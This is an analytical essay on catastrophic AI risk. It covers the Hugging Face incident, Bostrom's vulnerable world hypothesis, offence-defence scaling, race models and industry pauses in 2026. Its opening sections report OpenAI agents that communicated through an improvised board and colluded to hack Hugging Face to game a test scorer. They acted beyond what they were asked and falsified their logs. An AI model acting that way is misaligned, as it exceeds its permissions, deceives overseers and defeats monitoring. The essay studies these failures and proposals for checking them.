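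About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside what OpenAI had asked them to do.

The group was surprisingly well organized. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the rest. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. Their cooperation is a small, real example of what Tomašev and colleagues described.

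The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. Even falsification on this scale shows that safeguards that depend on the same logs are not independent.

Few of the agents acted as a check on the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report with readers' comments, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part. Refusing is better than joining, but it doesn't stop the agents that do join. Activity on the board fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended at once.

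The agents had much in common. One company made them all, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to a single internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards. The agents had tasks from the same test and the same mistaken belief about how the scorer would treat them. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff traced the breach to tests of an unreleased model on 7 May, so the problem predated July.

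Nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The agents were similar, could communicate freely once they had found the board, and could see the results of each other's work. Their large number should have made collusion harder, but the attack didn't need every agent. Having tens of thousands of agents running also made it more likely that at least one would find a way to reach the others.

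The incident is strong evidence that copies of a model can't be relied on to police one another. It is much weaker evidence about systems from rival makers, which would have different training and might have no reason to help one another. But each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was trying to pass its own test, and they cooperated because the same scorer blocked them all. Agents from competing companies could also face a common obstacle, such as a regulator or a monitoring system.

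Some caution about the report's details is reasonable because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable. One reader argued that investigators should have full editorial independence. These limits don't cast doubt on the central finding, since OpenAI itself says that its models communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into other companies' systems.

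The remedies in OpenAI's technical report on the incident include tighter confinement, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a centralized process for responding to incidents. A company can impose these on its own agents, but nobody could have imposed them on all 1,200 agents if they had belonged to 300 companies in a dozen countries.

### What would test the premise

A better experiment would put models from rival developers in the same situation. Researchers could give a group of agents a task that rewards secret cooperation, secretly instruct one agent to do something harmful, and record how often the others report it. They could then compare copies of one model, different models from one company, and models from several companies. They would also need to count false reports, because people soon ignore warnings that are often wrong.

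The premise would look much stronger if mixed groups exposed the harmful agent far more often than copies did, and kept this advantage as the models became more capable. It would look weak if mixed groups colluded about as readily as copies, or if their advantage shrank with each generation, as the trend in shared errors suggests it might. The researchers should also let the agents find unplanned ways to communicate, since the July incident began that way. Even a good result would apply only to harm that depends on collusion, not to harm that many systems cause together without any agreement.

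Real incidents could also provide evidence if outsiders can investigate them properly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether different instances of a model colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. The most persuasive evidence for mutual checking would be a case in which one company's AI exposed another company's misbehaving AI before any person noticed, and people then stopped the misbehaving system.

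People may not stop AI agents from coordinating even after a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

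## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

AI systems that never collude could still do great harm by obeying a malicious person. If everyone has powerful AI, both hospitals and the criminals who break into their computers have it. Sam Altman's hope that the good majority would contain the bad minority depends on how much damage one attacker can do before anyone responds, which may differ greatly between a computer virus and a biological one.

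### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Once drawn, a ball can't be put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

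In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, a battery, a metal object and some glass are enough. A government that understood the danger could close every physics department, but physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could also confiscate glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

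The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that almost everyone opposes.
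- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without facing extinction. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

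He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What makes the technology dangerous | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong reason to cause mass destruction | Nuclear arsenals that a first strike could wipe out |
| 2b | Many people have a reason to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
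| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk that everyone misjudges | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Wide access to AI matters most for Type 1, because the more people can use a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. A handful of rival governments with AI would worry more about Type 2a. A single careful laboratory with a monopoly could still cause a Type 0 disaster.

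A weapon that is fairly hard to make can still create a Type 1 vulnerability if it is destructive enough. Bostrom considers a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years.

There are four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change the population so that nobody has destructive motives, police everyone extremely effectively, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom sees limited promise in the first two, and thinks that stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe. That leaves policing and governance, and a general solution needs both. A country that watched its own citizens perfectly would still be exposed to a laboratory abroad, and police can't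 stop two governments that each have a reason to strike first. Bostrom says that dealing with Type 1 inventions in general would require real-time surveillance everywhere, which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone makes the invention.

He also suggests much milder measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories wouldn't need their own machines to make it.

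### The danger in the cure

Bostrom's paper describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes this scenario and objects in *d/acc* (2025) that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points to the Covid pandemic, which may have started with government-funded research, and to the World Health Organization's slowness in acknowledging that the virus was airborne. The origin of the pandemic is still in dispute, but he is right that a central authority can make mistakes that nobody else can correct.

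Surveillance that could stop any five people from building a weapon could also stop them from organizing an opposition party, and so help a regime make itself permanent. The freedom tag might therefore only exchange one existential risk for another. Bostrom would reply that even people who distrust governments would accept much more surveillance if it were truly necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. That seems true, but they would have to take the government's word that it was necessary, possibly before the weapon existed.

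The urn is also a crude model of invention, because the colour of a ball is fixed before anyone draws it. The danger of a real technology depends partly on what people have already invented. An engineered virus, for example, is less dangerous in a world with fast vaccines and clean indoor air. People can influence the order of inventions to some extent, and Buterin's own proposal relies on this.

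The hypothesis is very hard to test. Centuries without a black ball could mean that we have been lucky or that there isn't one. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for one, but it is little help in deciding how much freedom to give up in advance. Bostrom says that his argument doesn't settle whether more surveillance or a more unified world order would be desirable, because many other considerations matter too.

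### When both sides get stronger

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more, whereas people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

The balance between attack and defense might change when both sides spend more, as border walls illustrate. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an invader can go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of one. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

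Software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and the two sides search independently. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw. For a system with ten flaws, equal effort gives these results:

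| Flaws each side finds | Chance that defenders missed a given flaw | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding security flaws, attackers benefit until each side finds half the flaws, and defenders benefit after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they treat better AI tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' investment. Giving everyone a moderately good tool could therefore make computers less secure, while giving everyone an excellent one could make them more secure.

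The formula also shows that the expected number of zero-days depends heavily on who gets the tool first. If both sides improve from finding two flaws to finding eight, the number stays at 1.6. It falls to 0.4 if only the defenders improve and rises to 6.4 if only the attackers do.

Among other simplifications, Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that each side's discoveries are unrelated to the other's. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Shared blind spots make similar AI models poor checks on one another, but the similarity helps here. A company that examines its own software with the model its attackers use will probably find many of the flaws they would find. This is a fairly good argument for open weights in cybersecurity, provided the company does this before the attackers do.

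They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws while defenders search. AI now writes a great deal of new code, so N may be growing. In the model, a flaw stops being a threat as soon as a defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to write a fix, and then thousands of organizations have to install it.

The pattern doesn't apply everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it might hold for defence against drone swarms but was unlikely to hold for missile defence. They preferred to speak of "an" offence-defence balance for a particular kind of conflict instead of "the" balance. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1*, a forum essay on AI and biotechnology, calls the belief in a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. At the very least, evidence that AI helps defend software is a poor guide to whether it will help defend against disease.

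### Building the defences first

Buterin set out his position in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Fortune (2023), the essay endorsed much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but called for more caution about AI. Buterin called his alternative d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and don't require a central authority. Examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air, open-source vaccines and tools that help people judge information.

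Buterin believes that defence and decentralization depend on each other. Where attacking is easy, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then never gives up power. He criticizes people who want to decentralize AI but give too little attention to defence. He thinks they may avoid the dictator they fear and still create the conditions for another one.

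The objection Buterin found most convincing came from the AI safety community. It was that building all these defences might take decades, while AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin accepted this in his 2025 essay and proposed two measures.

One is legal liability for harm that AI causes, which would fall mostly on users and partly on the companies that develop and supply the AI. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment to do something catastrophic. A company with badly protected servers would then have a financial reason to secure them.

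Although he is a leading advocate of decentralized defence, he would want a central way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if liability proved too weak. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorization every week, and the signatures would apply to every chip or to none. Any one of the three could therefore halt large-scale AI everywhere. This avoids the Security Council's problem, where a single veto can block action, but one mistaken or hostile body could also shut down everyone's defences.

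Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. Some capable models already fit on small machines. Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, the open model Meta released in August, can run on a personal computer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position for different reasons. They expect AI to spread and change society more gradually than most people who worry about superintelligence do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. The usual alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping the most dangerous AI away from most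 people.

They object that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights, or another country publishes an equally good model, the policy may fail at once. Resilience spreads defences across society, so a hospital with good backups remains protected even if every attacker has the best model. According to a summary by the education researcher Downes, Kapoor also objects to extraordinary government intervention in general, because it tends to restrict people based on expected harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes.

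The main weakness of resilience is that it needs action from many more people. A resilience policy has to reach hospitals, water companies, software maintainers and public health agencies, many of which have little money to spare, while a nonproliferation policy can concentrate on a few AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. It attributes this to slow federal policymaking and to restrictions on AI companies being easier to justify than demands on society at large. It warns that if governments don't invest heavily, events may force them into more burdensome and less effective measures.

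Advocates of wide access face a serious problem. A well-prepared society might be able to give everyone powerful AI safely, but anyone who publishes a model today releases it into society as it is now. Governments can also restrict access and help society prepare at the same time. Even if the restrictions hold for only a year, hospitals and water companies can use that year to prepare.

### Dangerous without going rogue

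Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks most arguments about AI risk focus too much on systems that escape human control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give anyone who used it. Even a perfectly obedient system could help someone discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology capable of ending humanity. So the existential risk could be large even if rogue AI is implausible.

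Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and release a deadly airborne virus. Aligned systems should refuse. But developers draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places, and he doubts that armies would accept a system with restricted knowledge. People can also remove a model's safeguards. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent.

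Such cults are rare, but they exist. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with significant scientific expertise, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Police raids found enough sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen quotes. The group's attacks killed dozens. It was highly motivated but fairly bad at using its weapons, and Nielsen worries that AI will give similar groups the skill it lacked.

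Nielsen takes seriously the reply that societies usually allow an innovation, see what goes wrong and then fix it, as they did with the ozone hole. They could screen DNA orders for viral sequences, use police and intelligence agencies, and have AI help with all of it. He thinks this will work well at first. In the longer run, it will work only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up and if a defence exists. Simple weapons can be very hard to defend against, as nuclear weapons show.

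This argument weakens the case for alignment as a complete solution, but it doesn't show that recipes for ruin exist, and Nielsen says nobody knows of one yet. The argument also applies to a central project, since a single developer's superintelligence could discover the same recipe and the developer's staff could leak it. With wide access, though, more people would be able to ask an AI for one.

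An AI that escaped human control might carry out the attack itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has written about defending the world against an out-of-control AGI. Owners of well-behaved systems would have some disadvantages. They would have to protect other people's power grids and laboratories, often in countries where they had no authority. They would also obey the law and avoid hurting bystanders, which the rogue system would not have to do. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post, describes a "many-to-one" problem in which defenders have to secure many vulnerabilities but an attacker needs to succeed only once. It adds that if defensive AI could decisively overcome this problem in the most important fields, the world would depend less on difficult agreements such as a pause.

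### Computers

Attackers already use AI agents. Testimony published in June by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents against Asian technology companies, combining open-source tools with a memory system. The witness expected defenders to use AI to harden existing software and attackers to use AI to find new flaws.

Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of the security company Arkose Labs, told Axios that hackers would probably spend the next few months using AI to make existing operations cheaper and faster, rather than trying many new techniques. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan says that capable mid-tier models are already enough to give attackers a meaningful advantage, partly because so many organizations have old systems and install fixes inconsistently. If so, keeping the best models secret won't stop ordinary cybercrime.

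Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone security AI so that every system becomes harder to attack. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes a similar argument for open models. When a company keeps its code closed, only that company can inspect the code and fix its flaws, while AI makes attackers better at finding them from outside. Open models and tools give other defenders abilities that would otherwise belong to a few rich organizations. Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models, but this last point is sound, because a charity or a volunteer who maintains widely used software can't pay for a large security team.

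People with access to AI may not use it to secure their systems, and wide access makes a system safer only if someone maintains that system. A hospital with an excellent AI may still have scanners that run on software the manufacturer no longer supports, and a criminal can search thousands of hospitals for one such scanner.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried an approach between secrecy and general release. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did something similar through its Daybreak program. This is the best case in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where defenders can find eight flaws while attackers still find two. That advantage lasts only until attackers have a comparable AI model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months.

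The end of that period matters more for open weights than for closed models because, as Teruel told Axios, nobody can add filters to copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights a few months later is therefore much safer than publishing them immediately, provided defenders use the delay.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that every organization that uses software needs to strengthen its defences, ideally within months. It recommends that the US government help decide which flaws to fix first and act as a clearinghouse for security advice. In a separate call for collective defence, OpenAI recommends using cheaper models to check as many systems as possible and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. OpenAI also notes that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, so their operators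 need other protections.

Defender-first release also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Large technology companies and banks are easy to identify and vet. A small water company may be just as important to the people it serves, but it is less likely to have staff who could use the model. If developers choose only well-known partners, the weakest organizations will still be unprotected when attackers get similar capabilities. OpenAI opposes both releasing advanced cyber capabilities without restrictions and limiting them to a few organizations. That seems sensible, although OpenAI would also sell more subscriptions under the policy it recommends.

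The case for wide access is fairly strong in cybersecurity. Defenders can test their own systems without harming anyone, one fix can protect millions of computers, and most victims of an attack recover. The case is strongest when defenders get the new tools first.

### Pathogens

Defenders lack most of these advantages in biology. They can't distribute immunity over the internet like a software patch. They have to test a vaccine in people, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it, while the pathogen keeps copying itself without further effort from the attacker. Security researchers also learn a lot by attacking their own systems, but releasing a virus to test the defences against it would cause the catastrophe those defences are meant to prevent.

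The best direct evidence on whether AI helps amateurs is a randomized trial of 153 novices doing practical biology, which Hong and co-authors reported in February 2026. Access to AI made no significant difference on the main measure. This counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn anyone into a capable virologist. Practical laboratory skills are hard to learn from written advice, which may protect us for some time.

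The result has two important limits. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people split into two equal groups would find a significant difference only about two times in five.

People with scientific training, like some members of Aum Shinrikyo, may be a greater concern than novices. AI might help them by finding errors in their plans or replacing an expert they couldn't recruit, and a trial with novices wouldn't measure that. Repeating the trial with current models and including people with some laboratory experience would be more informative. Researchers could use harmless organisms and measure how far each group got.

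Wide access has benefits in biology too. Meta's essay mentions open-source models from Biohub, a research organization, that simulate cells and could help scientists anywhere. But a researcher studying cancer doesn't need a model that will help design a pandemic pathogen. Developers could publish many biological tools openly and restrict the few that would be most useful to an attacker, although the boundary won't always be clear. Nielsen thinks deep knowledge of nature inevitably includes dangerous knowledge, so a sufficiently capable general model might work out the dangerous knowledge its developers had left out.

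Governments can also control things other than AI. A person who asks a model to design a virus still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Under Bostrom's proposal, a few monitored companies would make DNA, so AI could be widely distributed while dangerous materials stayed under centralized control. The police might be able to enforce this without constantly watching everyone. The proposal would stop working if making DNA at home became cheap and easy, which is one reason Bostrom wanted to keep DNA-making machines out of private hands.

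Some defences work against many pathogens. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings filter their air, cheap devices detect the virus in a breath, and 60% of people wear masks or stay home when a device warns them. These measures don't require knowing in advance which airborne virus to expect, and together they reduce the average number of people each patient infects to below one, so the outbreak dies out.

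His example shows how good the defences would have to be. On the simplifying assumption that the 60% who follow the advice infect nobody, the outbreak shrinks only if each patient would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 people. A person with measles can infect about 15 others in a population without immunity. For a virus that contagious, air filters and similar measures would have to prevent five-sixths of infections for the masks and tests to stop the outbreak. That might be possible in new offices but much harder in crowded homes and in poor countries.

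These defences are also public goods, so private companies will probably build too few of them. Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund public goods without central planners, and he acknowledges that earlier attempts often became popularity contests. Until someone pays for the filters, the argument for distributing dangerous biological capabilities depends on defences that mostly don't exist.

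### Speed, cost and survival

In cybersecurity, the most important comparison is between how quickly defenders install fixes and how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Suppose defenders get a new model five months before attackers do, and need one month to find a flaw and another to write the fix. An organization that installs the fix within a month is safe with two months to spare. One that takes a year remains exposed for nine months after attackers get the model. If attackers had received the model on the first day and needed five weeks to find and exploit the flaw, even the fast organization would have been exposed for nearly two months. Regulators could measure much of this now by recording how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to install urgent fixes.

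A slow response does much more harm in an epidemic, because cases grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak grows about 180-fold in a month and nearly 33,000-fold in two. A vaccine or a warning that arrives a month earlier could therefore prevent almost all cases.

AI could also make more attacks profitable by lowering their cost. Suppose a break-in costs a criminal $1,000, succeeds once in 100 attempts and brings in $50,000 when it works. The average return is $500 per attempt, so the criminal loses money. If AI reduces the cost to $100, each attempt makes an average profit of $400, and small organizations that weren't worth attacking become targets. Defenders can make the attack unprofitable again by reducing the success rate below one in 500. That wouldn't deter a doomsday cult, which wouldn't care about profit and could use the lower cost to make more attempts.

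How much defenders gain from lowering attackers' success rate depends on whether society can survive a single successful attack. If defences stop 99% of computer break-ins, a country that faces 1,000 attempts will have about ten to clean up, which is an excellent result. But if ten groups each have a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, as in the earlier example, society still faces a frightening overall risk of nearly 10%.

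Some hacks could be just as hard to undo. If a thief posted a frontier model's weights online, a model that only selected defenders could use would become available to everyone, including people who want help making a virus. A misaligned AI that broke into data centres could copy itself to machines its developer didn't control. AI developers' computers therefore need much better protection than most, even if society can tolerate a steady number of ordinary break-ins elsewhere.

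## Whether more developers means a faster and less careful race

Protecting a frontier model from theft and testing it both take time and money, which a developer with close rivals may feel unable to spend. In Scott Alexander's 2015 parable, Dr. Amoral wins his race by skipping the tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the same worry into a small mathematical model, which helps show when extra competitors make a race more dangerous and when they don't.

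### The race in numbers

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by cutting corners.
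- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. At 0, it doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level (c − s), wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A team with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

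Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This was fairly realistic in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same safety level s, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is seε/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when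 s = µ/(en), or µ/(2e) for two teams. Each team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams can be more careful. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams, this is c/(e + 1).

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by ∆. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level more than ∆ below the leader's, but this stops being worthwhile once the leader's level has fallen to ∆/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of ∆/e, or complete safety if ∆ is larger than e. Extra teams raise the risk here because they narrow the average gap between the best two, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams. If µ is 2, the gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.18 with ten.

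The formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5. The values of µ and e are invented.

| What each team knows | µ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 2 | 19% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 2 | 23% | 45% | 65% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

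More teams usually mean more danger, but there are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and nobody knows their own capability, all the teams choose complete safety, so adding a few more makes no difference. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. But with ten teams, even fairly strong ones take risks, and the overall risk rises to 17%.

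Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. For two fully informed teams with µ at 2, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23% to 42%. The risk is also at least as high when teams know their capabilities as when they know nothing, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

Some of the model's simplifications favour centralization. It assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed, so a single team with no rivals would face no risk. A real monopolist could be as careful as possible and still misjudge its system. The model also treats every working AI as a success, even if its owner then becomes a dictator. It assumes that one winner decides everything, which would be wrong if AI improved gradually and several developers kept systems of similar strength. The model is therefore better evidence about how competition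 affects care than about whether one developer is safer than ten.

### What openness changes

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argues that sharing algorithms and source code would bring the leading developers closer together, because they would then differ mainly in their data and computing power. He imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could add it and still finish first, but one with only a month's lead would probably lose first place to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. In a large enough group of competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

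Openness also makes it less likely that one developer can keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which gives everyone less reason to race to be first. Companies may invest less in research if competitors can use their results for free. Bostrom took this possibility seriously, but he thought a developer that became slightly more open would probably still speed up progress.

In the earlier model, openness lowers µ and probably raises the number of teams, n. Both changes are dangerous, but openness may also lower enmity, e. With five fully informed teams, a µ of 5 and an e of 0.5, the risk is 22%. If openness reduces µ to 2 and attracts five more teams, the risk rises to 65%, and e would have to fall to about 0.1 to bring it back to 22%. Openness would therefore have to remove most of the reward for winning, and publishing some code and research would hardly do that while the developers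 kept their best models, chips and customers.

### Would one national project calm the race?

Merging all the developers in a country would end the race between them, but it might start a worse one between countries. Supporters of an American project usually argue that the first country with superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States should get there first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that if superintelligence would give a country this advantage, and if governments understand this and care above all about their own survival, then a race is extremely dangerous.

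A rival government would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might sabotage it or attack its data centres. Katzke and Futerman think the project could avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals didn't understand its importance, if it stayed secret, or if rivals thought they could win the race themselves. But their assumptions imply that rivals would understand its importance, and the project would be too big to hide. That leaves a close race, which the project's supporters hoped to avoid.

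Winning would bring further dangers. The project would have to control a system that it had built in a rush and that, by assumption, can defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it succeeded, the people in charge would have far more power at home than a democracy can normally restrain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on this argument, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

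Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 4, and the government would do better to race however confident it was. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

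Inspections could provide the necessary confidence. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but this looks doubtful now that the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell their models to the public. Their argument is also stronger against racing than against centralization. China might fear five American companies almost as much as one national project if it expected the US government to take over whichever company won. An international project that included China might not alarm it in the same way.

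### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. In February 2026 it changed this to a promise to pause only if it judges itself to be leading the race, according to a summary by Mentat. This resembles the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities and a team can be careful only if it is ahead. But a developer in second place can then continue without breaking its promise, which puts pressure on the leader to continue too.

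In June Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared AI development to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake (Quartz, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees in July, attributes this to the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they disagreed widely, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to voluntarily design ways to slow down before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

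Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work over the summer after their models hacked outside organizations. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

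On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. In 2023, when models were much weaker, he saw little point in slowing down, but he now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says came at "a real competitive cost".

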